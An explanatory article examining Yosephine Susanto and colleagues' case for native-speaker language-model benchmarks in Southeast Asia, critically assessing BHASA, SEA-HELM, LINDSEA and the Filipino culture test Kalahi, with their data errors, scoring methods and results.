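# Yosephine Susanto's case for testing language models with native-speaker benchmarks instead of translated ones

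## Who Yosephine Susanto is and what her team argues

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Every model gets the same items, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to label as positive or negative in mood. A script, a person or another model marks the answers according to a scoring rule, and the marks add up to a score. Developers use the scores to decide what to fix, and customers use them to choose which model to buy.

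Yosephine Susanto, a linguist in Singapore, works on benchmarks for the languages of Southeast Asia. In *SEA-HELM*, Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) count nearly 700 million speakers and more than 1,000 languages in the region. The large commercial models support few of those languages. Susanto and her co-authors argue that tests translated from English, especially by machine, inaccurately measure how well models perform there. They want native speakers to help build the tests, starting at the planning stage.

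Most non-English benchmarks began as English ones for practical reasons. A team that wants a Thai test can pay people to write and check thousands of new questions, or it can run an existing English set through a translation program, which can produce Tamil and Vietnamese versions too. Translation also gives every language the same questions, so in principle a lower score in Tamil than in Thai can't be the result of harder questions. OpenAI used translation in 2023, when it reported GPT-4's scores in Indonesian, Thai and other languages on a machine-translated version of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Translated benchmarks still have the widest coverage. According to *DeepSEA* (2026), a study of 12 Southeast Asian languages, the only existing benchmarks that cover all 12 are FLORES-200, a collection of translated sentences, and Belebele, a reading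 test derived from it.

A *native benchmark* consists of items originally written in the language under test. In IndoNLI, for example, a model reads pairs of sentences written in Indonesian and has to decide whether one follows from the other. A *translated benchmark* consists of items that people or a machine translated from another language, usually English. In XCOPA, a translation of the English test COPA, a model has to choose the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event.

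*Localisation* means changing more than the wording of a translated item so that it makes sense in the target language and culture. An English test may require a model to answer in capital letters, for example, but Thai script has no capitals. When Susanto and colleagues adapted an English test of instruction-following, they dropped such items and replaced instructions about how often a letter should appear with instructions about numbers.

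Linguists call the features that distinguish translated text from text first written in the same language *translationese*. For instance, Indonesian speakers often leave out pronouns that are obvious from context. A translator who stays close to an English original may translate every "he" and "she", and the result is grammatical but sounds foreign.

### Susanto, AI Singapore and SEA-LION

Susanto earned her doctorate in linguistics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, where she researched emotion and sentiment analysis, the automatic labelling of text by mood. She now works at AI Singapore and the National University of Singapore. She has no known talk, interview or essay on benchmarks, so the case for native-speaker tests comes from papers she co-wrote.

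Her part in those papers has grown. *BHASA* (Leong, Susanto and colleagues, 2023) presented the team's first test suite for the region. Wei Qi Leong and Jian Gang Ngui were co-first authors, and Susanto was credited as a "major contributor". She and Ngui designed and managed the suite's grammar tests and questions about culture, and she helped analyze the results. Her author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, lists her as fourth of seven authors on *Kalahi* (2024), a test of everyday Filipino culture led by Jann Railey Montalan. She is first and corresponding author of the 2025 paper on SEA-HELM, an enlarged and renamed BHASA, and third of eight authors on *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural reasoning.

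Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* describes AI Singapore as a national network of AI research institutions that dates from 2017. AI Singapore also builds SEA-LION, a family of open language models that SEA-HELM ranks. The National Research Foundation, a Singapore government body, funds both the tests and the models.

AI Singapore therefore runs a benchmark that tests its own models against competitors. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025), SEA-LION and SeaLLM, a rival from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out within days of each other in December 2023, and a third regional family, Sailor, followed a few months later. SEA-HELM has scored all three families. Public money is also at stake. In a government speech, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025) called SEA-LION one of two national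 models under a S$70 million programme. Susanto is among the contributors to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on a recent version, which uses SEA-HELM scores to measure progress.

None of this shows that the ranking is rigged. The team has published its evaluation code, and in the 2025 paper it named DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as the strongest of the open models it tested. But people who know in detail what a test rewards will tend to build models that do well on it, even if no one intends to cheat. That is a reason to want evidence on native benchmarks from researchers who have no model of their own in the ranking.

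### What the team holds against translated tests

The argument contains three claims, and a reader can accept one of them without the others.

**Translation introduces errors and unnatural language.** Leong and colleagues found an example in the Indonesian version of XCOPA. The English original is "The family searched the neighborhood," but the Indonesian sentence means that the family looked for its neighbours. The item asks for a cause, and the correct answer is that the family's dog had run away. A missing dog explains searching the neighbourhood much better than it explains looking for the neighbours, so a model that interprets the Indonesian correctly may be less likely to choose that answer.

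Professional translators produced XCOPA, however, so the example counts against any unchecked translation, not only machine translation. The team's evidence on machine translation concerns prompts, the instructions given to a model with each item. Leong and colleagues cite MEGA, an earlier multilingual evaluation in which machine-translated prompts often contained errors that lowered models' results. They therefore had native speakers translate the team's prompts by hand, which was harder than they had expected.

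Susanto's team found no good equivalents in their four languages for "premise", "hypothesis" and "entailment", which are standard terms in English tests of reasoning. They replaced "entailment" with "If X is true, Y must be true". Indonesian has two words for "summary". *Ringkasan* is a shortened text, while *rangkuman* is one shortened systematically to keep the essence. In Tamil, the verb form in "please answer" depends on how much respect the speaker wants to show the listener, and the English doesn't indicate which form to use. A translation program will produce some wording in each case, but it will match a Tamil examiner's choice only by luck.

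Translationese is a separate problem because it can remain even when every sentence is translated accurately. The team relies on research in translation studies that goes back to Martin Gellerstam's 1986 work on Swedish novels translated from English. That research gives good reason to think that translated and native text differ, but it doesn't show how much the difference would change a model's score, or in which direction. A model that learned its Indonesian partly from translated web pages might score higher on translationese than on native Indonesian.

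**Content translated from English leaves out what matters locally.** Better translation cannot fix this problem. A question about the US Constitution is still about the US Constitution when it is translated perfectly into Thai, and a test built from English questions does not cover what a Thai speaker would expect a competent assistant to know. Susanto and colleagues connect this with "cultural erasure", a term they take from other researchers for the loss of local variety in favour of stereotyped or uniform views.

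Some of the support for Susanto's case comes from a translated benchmark she helped make. *Global MMLU* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and a large team, extends MMLU to 42 languages and marks some questions as culturally sensitive and others as culturally neutral. According to its abstract, on *Yosephine Susanto*, the ranking of models changes when only the sensitive questions count. This implies that the trouble is concentrated in those questions, since the neutral ones are presumably safer to translate.

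The team also criticizes the content of some tests that were never translated from English. Large opinion surveys, such as the World Values Survey, cover subjects that outsiders may have chosen, and collections of local exam questions mainly test factual knowledge. Susanto and colleagues think both miss how individuals decide and act in daily life, so a test written in the local language can still be poor evidence about culture.

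Susanto and colleagues argue that community members must take part at every stage of making a test, and write that they involve native speakers in both "dataset planning and construction". In this approach, usually called participatory, members of the community that a test concerns help choose its topics, write its items and check them. The reasoning follows from the complaint about content. A native speaker who sees only the finished test can fix a clumsy sentence, but by then it is late to point out that the test leaves out topics that matter locally.

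The participants were paid native speakers, mostly students at local universities or members of the public, whom the team recruited through public advertisements. They worked as translators and as annotators, who label or rate test items. The later *SEA-NLI* project also had annotators score its items for cultural relevance and naturalness. In the finished set, Filipino items averaged 4.98 for relevance and Singaporean items 3.69, the lowest of eight cultures, so asking people from the region did not produce equally relevant items for every culture.

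This claim has the least direct evidence. The SEA-HELM paper presents participation as part of its "design philosophy", but a proper test of the claim would need two versions of one benchmark, one built with speakers throughout and one that speakers only checked at the end. Participation also raises the awkward question of who speaks for a community, and Susanto's earlier field is instructive here. In *Do You Feel Less Emotional When Speaking Javanese?*, an undated abstract on the vocabulary of emotion, she describes a study in which more than 3,000 people rated Indonesian emotion words. Javanese speakers showed a different pattern from people who spoke only Indonesian, and she warns against treating "Indonesian" as a homogeneous cultural group. The same warning applies to a benchmark that consults a few dozen Indonesians, which can be native and participatory and still reflect mainly the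 habits of young, educated people from one island.

### Careful translation is acceptable

The papers prefer native data but do not rule out translation. In 2023 Leong and colleagues preferred data originally in the target language "as far as possible", and otherwise accepted work by professional translators or translations clearly made with care for accuracy. In 2025 Susanto and colleagues kept this preference, with careful translation by native speakers as the fallback. *SEA-LION-v4.8* uses nearly the same wording but also asks for localisation.

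The team's practice is consistent with this. SEA-HELM's tests of following instructions and holding a conversation are human translations of English originals, localised for the region. Ngui's (2025) slides, *SEA-HELM Framework and Leaderboard*, list translating tests among the suite's objectives, along with creating and collating them. The 2026 version added a short edition of *Global MMLU*. The 2025 suite even includes one machine-translated set, the Tamil test of whether one sentence follows from another. That set does not fit well with the team's own standards, and it was already in BHASA two years earlier.

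The team rejects translation that no competent speaker has checked or adapted. It prefers native writing, but its closest thing to a requirement is that native speakers be involved. Requiring native writing would be hard in practice. *DeepSEA* looked at three international benchmarks built from questions of local origin and found that none included Sundanese, Ilocano or Cebuano, which together have some 60 million speakers. For those speakers, a carefully translated test may be the only broad one available for some time.

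## BHASA and SEA-HELM: language tests checked and written by native speakers

BHASA, the team's 2023 suite, drew mostly on datasets that other researchers had published, some native and some translated. Its main part covered eight tasks in Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai and Tamil, such as summarising news articles, spotting abusive posts and answering questions about a passage. Leong and colleagues ran GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 on these tasks and examined the data and the answers closely. They found mistakes in well-known tests, both native and translated.

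### Mistakes in translated and native data

XCOPA, the set of questions about everyday causes and effects, should have 250 questions in each language that ask for a cause and 250 that ask for an effect. The Thai version labeled all 500 as asking for an effect, so half of its questions asked models for an effect when the answer key gave a cause. The counts were also off in Turkish (by 51), Swedish (by 37), and Indonesian and Italian (by 4 each), so five of the 11 languages had faulty labels. XCOPA's makers had hired professional translators and reported near-perfect agreement among annotators. Leong and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had mentioned the problem, so some published Thai results may be based on the mislabeled questions.

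The wrong labels probably show that nobody who reads Thai checked the finished questions against their labels. They aren't translation errors, since someone could scramble the same column in a test written in Thai from the start.

FLORES-200, the collection of translated sentences, contains mistranslations. In one English sentence, the authorities warn residents near a nuclear plant to stay indoors, turn off air-conditioners and not drink tap water. The Indonesian translator took "plant" to mean vegetation, so in the translation the authorities warn residents about plants that must stay outdoors, turn off the air-conditioning and not drink tap water. Another Indonesian sentence leaves out the word "moderate" from a report of a moderate earthquake and changes the time from 10:08 to 8:08 in the evening. Leong and colleagues point out the missing word but not the changed time.

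A program scores a model's translation by comparing it with these reference sentences, so three native speakers per language judged 20 of them in each direction, alongside the models' translations. For English into Indonesian, they accepted on average 6 of the 20 references and 10 of GPT-4's translations. For English into Thai, they accepted about 14 references and 7 of GPT-4's translations. The judges often disagreed and the samples were tiny, but the results are still a reason to put less trust in scores based on the Indonesian references.

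The native data also had faults. One question in IndicQA, a Tamil reading-comprehension dataset, asks when India's national committee for space research was founded. The answer key gives 1945, but that year isn't in the passage, and the committee was founded in 1962. Another question asks for one of the lakes dug under the Pallava dynasty, but the key lists three, so GPT-4's answer didn't match the key even though it correctly named one.

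XL-Sum, a collection of BBC articles with summaries, did worse. Native speakers rated the Indonesian reference summaries 1.73 out of 5 for relevance and judged only 30% of them faithful to the article. Many contained facts that weren't in the article. GPT-4's summaries, when it was prompted in Indonesian, scored 4.03 for relevance and 83% for faithfulness. These sets had flaws even though they were originally written in the language, just as XCOPA did even though it was professionally translated, and in both cases it took a reader of the language to notice them.

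The team also compared English instructions with its hand-translated ones and found that the choice could change scores a great deal. GPT-3.5 got 56.8% on the Tamil cause-and-effect questions with English instructions but 1.6% with Tamil ones, because it mostly failed to give an answer. GPT-4's score for detecting abusive Thai posts rose from 61.5 with English instructions to 70.7 with Thai ones. Testing only with English instructions would miss both effects.

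### LINDSEA: grammar tests written from scratch

The team wrote its own test of grammar and meaning, LINDSEA (Linguistic Diagnostics for Southeast Asian Languages), which began with Indonesian and Tamil. Linguists read reference grammars and research papers, listed constructions that matter in each language, and worked with native speakers to write sentences for each construction. Comparable English tests often generate thousands of sentences from templates, and some of those sentences sound odd. LINDSEA has far fewer, usually ten per construction.

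Much of it consists of minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one respect and only one is acceptable. For example, *Tono membuatkan Tini kue* means "Tono makes Tini a cake", but swapping the last two words makes the sentence unacceptable with that meaning. Three native speakers checked about a fifth of the Indonesian pairs, discussed the doubtful ones with the linguists, and voted again on those after revision. The team dropped two constructions that the speakers could not agree on. After this process, all three speakers agreed on 75 of 78 pairs.

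GPT-4 tended to choose option B. When B was always correct, it scored 97.5% on the Tamil pairs with Tamil instructions. To avoid rewarding lucky answers, Leong and colleagues asked each question three times with the options in varying order, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. GPT-4's Tamil average was then 48.2%.

The Indonesian word *dirinya*, roughly "himself" or "herself", shows what a translated test would miss. In the sentence *Tono mengatakan bahwa Tina menyalahkan dirinya atas kesalahan tersebut* ("Tono said that Tina blamed *dirinya* for the mistake"), *dirinya* can refer to Tono, the subject of the main clause, and native speakers preferred that reading. Linguists call this a long-distance reflexive. GPT-4 answered "Tina" and explained that Tina blamed herself. A test translated from English would be unlikely to contain this question, because "herself" in the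 English sentence could only refer to Tina.

GPT-4's answer is a possible reading, however, so its low score on these items means that it departed from native speakers' preferences. It doesn't mean that each answer was plainly wrong. These were its Indonesian scores in 2023, with English instructions, on questions about who or what a word refers to:

| Type of question | Origin | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
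| Pronoun puzzles that need common sense | translated from English | 61 of 72 |
| Long-distance reflexives | written for LINDSEA | 3 of 10 |
| Resumptive pronouns | written for LINDSEA | 2 of 10 |
| Dropped pronouns | written for LINDSEA | 10 of 10 |

A resumptive pronoun is one like the "him" in "the man that I met him", which standard English rejects. Leong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was treating Indonesian as if it followed English rules. The first three rows fit this explanation well, but the last one doesn't, because GPT-4 got every case of dropped pronouns right even though English doesn't normally drop them.

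Ten items are too few to give a precise figure. By a standard calculation, 3 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%. That range is still below the translated puzzles' range of about 75% to 91%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the sets also differed in format, since the puzzles offered two options and the reflexive questions were open, and nobody matched them for difficulty. The team also couldn't explain why GPT-3.5, the weaker model, got 6 of 10 reflexive questions right when the instructions were in Indonesian.

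In Tamil, GPT-4 did worse on one kind of native item than on translated ones and better on another. It got 9 of 58 translated puzzles right, none of the ten reflexives and all ten dropped pronouns. These sets can therefore reveal a specific weakness, such as GPT-4's trouble with *dirinya*, that a developer could investigate with more items, but they can't show that translated tests in general make a model look better than it is.

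### SEA-HELM's five pillars

SEA-HELM added Filipino to BHASA's four languages and turned the results into a public ranking. Susanto and colleagues divide the 2025 suite into five "pillars". The first contains the older language tasks, such as mood labelling, translation and reasoning, and the second contains instruction-following and conversation. The third is LINDSEA, the fourth covers culture with the Filipino test Kalahi, and the fifth covers safety.

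BHASA had tested culture differently, by asking GPT-4 in Indonesian and Tamil about proverbs, folk tales, historical figures and customs and having native speakers mark the answers. GPT-4 scored zero for writing *pantun*, short rhymed poems whose opening lines don't have to relate to their message, because it kept missing the rhyme scheme and putting the message first. BHASA's culture questions mostly tested factual knowledge, which the team later criticised in other people's benchmarks, and the 2025 suite doesn't include them. That left the suite with no culture test for Indonesian, Tamil, Thai or Vietnamese. It also had no LINDSEA for Thai or Vietnamese.

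The instruction-following test, SEA-IFEval, is the clearest case of localisation in the suite. Native speakers translated and adapted an English test whose instructions a simple program can check, such as a demand for a certain format. For instance, they dropped the instructions about capital letters. English tests rarely need to penalise answers in the wrong language, but SEA-IFEval does, because a perfectly formatted reply in English is a failure for a Thai user. The team multiplies a model's accuracy by the share of its answers in the right language, so a model that follows 80% of the Thai instructions but answers in Thai only half the time scores 40%.

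Conversation is harder to mark. SEA-MTBench, translated and localised from the English MT-Bench, gives a model a request and then a follow-up. A version of GPT-4 compares each reply with GPT-3.5's and picks the better one. Two years earlier, Leong and colleagues had refused to use a model as a judge. They objected that no one had shown such judges to be reliable in Southeast Asian languages, that they favour answers from certain models, including themselves, and that the order or length of the answers can affect their verdicts. They also thought GPT-4 should not mark its own answers.

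Susanto and colleagues call the judge an approximation of human preferences, and explain that comparing every model with one fixed opponent keeps the number of judgements manageable. Their description of the test gives no figures for how often the judge agrees with Tamil or Filipino speakers. This is a weak point in a suite built on native judgement, because the judge is a later version of GPT-4, and BHASA had found that GPT-4 lacked knowledge of much Tamil grammar.

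### More translated tests than native ones

Susanto and colleagues mark every dataset in the 2025 suite as native or translated. Counting each task once for each language, with LINDSEA's two parts separate, gives 22 native entries and 28 translated ones:

| Task | Native | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Mood of a text | Filipino, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | Tamil |
| Questions about a passage | Indonesian, Tamil | Filipino, Thai, Vietnamese |
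| Metaphor | Indonesian | none |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Indonesian | Filipino, Tamil (by machine), Thai, Vietnamese |
| Cause and effect | none | all five |
| Summarising | all five | none |
| Translation | none | all five |
| Following instructions | none | all five |
| Conversation | none | all five |
| LINDSEA, meaning in context | Indonesian, Tamil | none |
| LINDSEA, grammar | Indonesian, Tamil | none |
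| Culture (Kalahi) | Filipino | none |
| Abusive language | Filipino, Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese | none |

Indonesian is the only language with more native entries than translated ones, eight to four. Filipino and Tamil each have four native and six translated entries, while Thai and Vietnamese each have three and six. The suite averages task scores within each broad ability, then counts the abilities equally toward a language's score. For Thai and Vietnamese, three of the six abilities (reasoning, instruction-following and conversation) are measured only with translated tests.

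Even the native count may be too high. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the suite's later Burmese part, classifies the Burmese section of XL-Sum as adapted from English. Susanto and colleagues count XL-Sum as native in all five of their languages. If those articles were also adapted from English, the number of native entries falls to 17.

Some of the imbalance is hard to avoid, because a translation test needs the same sentence in two languages and somebody has to translate it. The imbalance also reflects where native data comes from. Tweets, product reviews and news articles already exist, so a researcher only has to collect and label them. Good reasoning problems and two-step conversations have to be invented, and for these the team mostly translated English ones. Only five of the native entries, LINDSEA's four and Kalahi, are tests the team wrote itself.

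This concession matters because half of a model's Vietnamese score on SEA-HELM comes from translated tests. The suite makes sense only if translations that native speakers have checked and adapted can measure something worth knowing.

### The work of adding a language

Batayan, the Filipino extension, grew out of the team's work on translating and adapting English tasks for SEA-HELM. The team started with little native Filipino text. The mood and abuse tasks used native tweets about Philippine elections, but the reading questions, the inference test and the cause-and-effect test came from elsewhere and needed human translation. Election tweets are also a narrow sample of Filipino, so a model could handle political insults well and still misread a complaint about a late delivery.

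Aung and colleagues, who describe their work on Burmese in more detail, had much the same problem. They found the existing Burmese translations of three datasets, including FLORES, so poor that they had native speakers redo them. They corrected typing errors in the mood test so that models wouldn't lose marks because of them, but kept strange spellings in the abuse test because people distort words on purpose to get past filters. They also kept text that mixed English and Burmese, because people in Myanmar write that way online.

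Of the 3,920 items, 1,000 come from text first written in Burmese. Annotators approved almost every translation as complete, fluent and sensible, with average agreement of 99%. But a sentence can pass those checks and still sound translated, so the translations needed a last round of revision for naturalness. The annotators were 18 to 25 years old and mostly students in international programmes, a group that probably reads more English than most Burmese speakers.

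Paying for enough people is difficult even for a regional project. *SEA-NLI*, which now supplies most of SEA-HELM's culture scores, lists 27 native speakers as annotators for its finished set, eight of them Thai and only one Filipino. If that person rated the Filipino items, the near-perfect average those items received for cultural relevance reflects only one person's opinion.

Susanto and colleagues admit several limits of the 2025 suite. It covered only five languages. Each score came from a single run, with no error bars, because they assumed that a model set to minimum randomness answers the same way each time. The safety pillar tested only whether a model could recognise abusive text. They say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a model that labels an insult correctly can still give dangerous advice.

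### SEA-HELM in 2026

According to the January 2026 release notes by Susanto and colleagues, the suite has since added Malay and Burmese, some tasks in Lao and Khmer, and new categories for knowledge and images. By September the main ranking covered seven languages: Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* describes the new tests. *SEA-NLI* supplies culture questions for all seven languages, and the knowledge category now includes Thai school and professional exams alongside the short *Global MMLU*. A safety test checks whether models can recognise culturally inappropriate requests and replies. LINDSEA now has a version in which the model must write a sentence using a given construction, which is harder to pass by guessing than a choice between A and B.

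The team also now has each model answer every question eight times instead of once, at its normal settings, and averages the results. It then recalculates the score on 2,000 random redraws of the questions to estimate the margin of error. The team also uses models for more of the grading. GPT-4.1 grades the conversations, and a model grades the open-ended answers in a new version of Kalahi.

Google DeepMind's undated page *AI Singapore* ranks SEA-LION v4 fourth of 55 models overall and first for Tamil and Filipino. The scores published in September 2026 compare the newer SEA-LION v4.8 only with models from the chip company NVIDIA, including those it is based on, so they don't show where it ranks among all the models. The larger v4.8 model averaged 63.4, compared with 49.3 for the NVIDIA model it is based on.

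The averages hide large differences between languages. The same NVIDIA model scored 70.8 in Indonesian and 5.0 in Burmese, where zero is roughly the score for guessing. SEA-LION's extra training raised the Burmese score to 31.4. A buyer in Yangon could not tell from the regional average, or from an English test, how poorly the original model handled Burmese.

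## Kalahi: a test of everyday Filipino culture written with Filipinos

*KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of culture from the sociologist Ann Swidler, who described it as a toolkit of strategies that people use to handle situations. On this view, a person's culture shows in what they choose to do, such as whether they correct a respected elder or keep quiet. The Filipino word *kalahi* means someone of the same people, and the test checks whether a model answers as such a person would.

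The team's complaint about surveys and exams comes from a distinction between "top-down" and "bottom-up" tests. Susanto and colleagues call a test top-down if its content comes mainly from sources that sum up the knowledge, opinions or values of a whole population. PH-Eval, an earlier test of Filipino culture, drew on government websites and academic documents, and its questions were written in English. The team also counts the regional tests SeaExam and SeaBench as top-down. A bottom-up test starts from what individuals say they would do. A top-down question might ask which religion most Filipinos follow, while a bottom-up one might ask what to do when relatives offer you a drink.

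Montalan and colleagues want both top-down and bottom-up tests, but they concentrate on bottom-up ones because few exist. The distinction isn't strict. Kalahi itself began with search statistics, a top-down source, and they list BHASA as bottom-up although its culture questions mostly tested factual knowledge.

### From search terms to 150 questions

The team first looked at what people in the Philippines searched for on Google and YouTube from 2018 to 2023. The most popular searches were for things like COVID news, translations and song lyrics. These covered too little of daily life to make a test, so the team used them only as starting topics for discussion.

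Three linguists and research experts then led sessions with four native speakers. They asked what the speakers liked and disliked about being Filipino, whether and how they would tell a respected elder that he was wrong, and which areas they would never visit. The speakers turned the discussions into 84 prompts in Filipino, each with at least three "relevant" and three "irrelevant" replies.

The team requires a relevant reply to be helpful and harmless. A helpful reply is one the person can act on, given the morals, restrictions and preferences of the culture. A harmless reply suggests nothing illegal, taboo or culturally insensitive. An irrelevant reply may still sound sensible to someone from elsewhere.

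Montalan, who grew up in the Philippines, took the drafts to 17 people in three focus groups: a middle-income family of five, seven lower- to middle-income workers who mix Tagalog and English, and five upper-income professionals who mainly speak English. The participants reworded many prompts and replies, but their most important suggestion was to add personal circumstances. They found all the relevant replies acceptable, but thought the best one depended on things like the person's money, religion or closeness to the others involved.

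Adding these circumstances brought the total to 150 prompts, each with one reply marked as best. Many prompts are therefore variations on the same situation. Social etiquette is the largest topic, with 26 prompts, followed by work with 20, while beliefs and practices have only four.

Finally, three native speakers who had not helped write the test answered all 150 prompts. For each prompt, they saw the best reply mixed in with the irrelevant ones and picked what an average Filipino would do. On average, they agreed with the answer key 89.1% of the time. All three chose the best reply on 111 prompts, and at least two did on 142.

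### The grandmother's hand

In one item, a nine-year-old at a family reunion writes that their grandmother has held out her hand, and asks what to do. The best reply is to take her hand gently and place it against one's forehead. Filipino children use this gesture, called *mano*, to show respect to their elders. Another relevant reply describes the same gesture less fully. One irrelevant reply is to shake her hand, which an English-speaking test writer would probably have marked as correct.

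The model doesn't see a list of options. Instead, a program measures how probable the model finds each reply as a continuation of the prompt. Longer replies would tend to lose, because every extra word lowers the probability, so the program divides the logarithm of the probability by the reply's length in bytes (roughly, its number of letters). Converting the result back from a logarithm gives a number between 0 and 1 for each reply, here called *p*. The team calculates two scores from it:

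- **MC1** compares the best reply with the irrelevant ones. The model gets 1 point if the best reply has the highest *p*, and otherwise 0.
- **MC2** = (sum of *p* for the relevant replies) ÷ (sum of *p* for all replies).

Suppose the three relevant replies to the nine-year-old get 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and the three irrelevant ones get 0.59, 0.57 and 0.55. MC2 is then 1.80 ÷ 3.51, or about 0.51. The model gets its MC1 point if the best reply is the one with 0.62, but not if it is the one with 0.58, because an irrelevant reply got 0.59. MC2 is the same in both cases.

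### What the models scored in 2024

Montalan and colleagues tested nine models, all of them small even for 2024, so these results are not a guide to current models. Random guessing would score 24.3% on MC1. For four of the models, six native speakers also judged free-form answers to 60 prompts. The last column gives the number of answers that most judges thought a Filipino could act on within the culture.

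| Model | Claims Filipino support | MC1 | MC2 | Usable free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeaLLMs 3 7B | yes | 46.0% | 0.507 | 23 of 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 44.0% | 0.507 | 34 of 60 |
| Qwen 2 7B | yes | 43.3% | 0.506 | 15 of 60 |
| Sailor 7B | yes | 42.7% | 0.506 | not judged |
| Gemma 2 9B | no | 40.7% | 0.506 | 45 of 60 |
| SEA-LION 2.1 8B | no | 40.0% | 0.505 | not judged |
| Aya 23 8B | yes | 30.7% | 0.506 | not judged |
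| Falcon 7B | no | 26.7% | 0.502 | not judged |
| BLOOMZ 7B | no | 25.3% | 0.501 | not judged |

The best model scored far below the validators' 89.1%, and AI Singapore's own SEA-LION came sixth. The MC2 scores are all close to 0.5, partly because dividing by length pushes them towards it, and the team calls the differences "potentially insignificant". The best reply about the grandmother is 85 bytes long in Filipino. For two replies of that length, one relevant and one irrelevant, an MC2 of 0.507 would mean that the model gave the relevant one about eleven times the probability of the other. MC2 is therefore weak evidence that the models barely distinguished relevant replies from irrelevant ones, and MC1 is the more informative score.

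The table gives little support to Montalan and colleagues' conclusion that models with Filipino support generally do better. Llama 3.1, whose developers don't claim Filipino support, beat three of the four models whose developers do. The supported group has the higher average, 40.7% against 35.3%, but only because Falcon and BLOOMZ, two older unsupported models, did barely better than chance. Without those two, the unsupported group averages 41.6%. With 150 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test can't reliably rank the six models that scored between 40% and 46%.

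The free-form answers contradict the claim more directly. The judges preferred both models without Filipino support, and Gemma 2 had three times as many usable answers as Qwen 2. Qwen 2 often wrote nonsense, and its reply to the nine-year-old suggested thanking the grandmother with a swear word. Gemma 2 also came first or joint first on seven of the eight automatic measures that compared free answers with the reference replies. The team illustrates its claim with a good answer from Gemma 2, even though that model is one of those without Filipino support.

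This is also a problem for multiple-choice scoring, since the model with the highest MC1 score came third of four when people judged the models' written answers. Montalan and colleagues' results strongly support their advice to avoid relying on any single measure and to have people check the answers as well.

### Whose choices count as Filipino

The test had only three validators, and the team says that considerably more people should take it. Most validators chose the best reply on nearly 95% of the prompts, which is good evidence that the answer key isn't arbitrary, but the disagreements matter too. In one item, people at a wake invite the user to join in their gambling, and two of the three validators didn't choose the best reply, which is to join. Gambling helps visitors stay awake with the body, and part of the winnings goes to the bereaved family.

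The team suggests that their personal opinions on gambling affected their answers. That may be right, or Filipinos may disagree about gambling at wakes and the answer key takes one side. Three people are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

The sample is also narrow in geography and age. Everyone in the focus groups had spent most of their life in Metro Manila. At least 12 of the 17 were aged 25 to 34, and nobody was over 54. Montalan and colleagues acknowledge the geographic limit and say that "Filipino culture" in their study means the values of people from the capital region. A farmer in Mindanao might answer some of these questions differently, and Kalahi would mark a model that gave his answer as wrong.

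The personal circumstances are the team's main answer to the worry that there is no average Filipino. They help because a poor parent and a rich one can now have different best replies. The team also believes these details make the test hard for models, but has little evidence of this. When it removed them, all nine MC1 scores fell by about 1 to 5 points, though they should have risen if the questions had become easier. The version without these details had only about 84 prompts, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, and the team says it can't yet determine the effect.

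Another item shows a deeper problem with using common behaviour as the standard. A parent writes that their eight-year-old has severe flu and that they aren't rich, and asks what they can do. Gemma 2 advised rest, plenty of water and soft, nutritious food, which the team judged culturally relevant. Llama 3.1 advised taking the child to hospital and calling local health services, which the team judged irrelevant. The team reasoned that treatment can be expensive in the Philippines, so lower- and middle-income parents usually try home remedies first.

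Criticising advice that ignores money is fair, but severe flu can kill a child, so going to hospital may be the safer advice. The parent asked for help, and what other parents usually do is only part of the answer. Those parents avoid hospitals because they can't afford them, so their choice reflects prices more than values. The team's definition of "harmless" covers what is illegal, taboo or insensitive, but not what is medically dangerous. A better reply would explain how to care for the child at home, which symptoms need a doctor, and where to find affordable treatment.

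A similar conflict arises in an item about a high-school student whose relatives invite them to drink. Kalahi's best reply is to try a little, if a parent allows it and the relatives can look after the student. Gemma 2 suggested thanking the relatives and explaining that the student wasn't comfortable drinking. Its answer differs from Kalahi's, but many parents would prefer it. For items like these, a high Kalahi score means a model can predict what people in Manila would do, and a developer would need a separate test of whether its advice is safe.

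### FilBench and later versions

SEA-HELM uses a different version of Kalahi, which slides from AI Singapore (2025) describe as a multiple-choice test with "most relevant", relevant and irrelevant options, so its scores are not comparable with those of 2024.

Researchers outside AI Singapore have also used Kalahi. *FilBench* (Miranda, Aco and colleagues, 2025) combined it with other existing datasets to test 27 models on Filipino, Tagalog and Cebuano. GPT-4o came first with about 72%, and the best regional model, SEA-LION v3 70B, scored 61%.

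The cultural part of FilBench includes Kalahi's 150 items, 510 local exam questions, 100 questions about word meanings, and 14,042 questions from *Global MMLU*, the translated test of academic knowledge. Miranda and colleagues define the score as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so Kalahi makes up about 1% of the cultural score and translated questions make up 95%. SEA-LION v3 70B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick led this category with 76.8% each, but those scores are almost no indication of how they did on Kalahi.

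FilBench allows a much more convincing test of whether regional training helps than the Kalahi paper's comparison of nine unrelated models, because it includes three SEA-LION models and the models they were built from. In the cultural category, the extra training raised the large Llama model's score from 72.2% to 76.8% and the small one's from 52.1% to 59.9%, while the Gemma model gained less than a point. Each score has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so no single gain is certain, but all three models improved. The team's own *SEA-NLI* also found that a SEA-LION model always did better than the Gemma model it came from.

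Miranda and colleagues also measured how often models gave the same answers. On the Kalahi items, the five strongest non-regional models had an agreement score of only 0.187, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers take this as a sign that models interpret cultural content very differently. But the same five models agreed about as little when sorting texts by topic and mood, in a category where they all scored close to 90%, so their low agreement on Kalahi doesn't show that they did badly on it.

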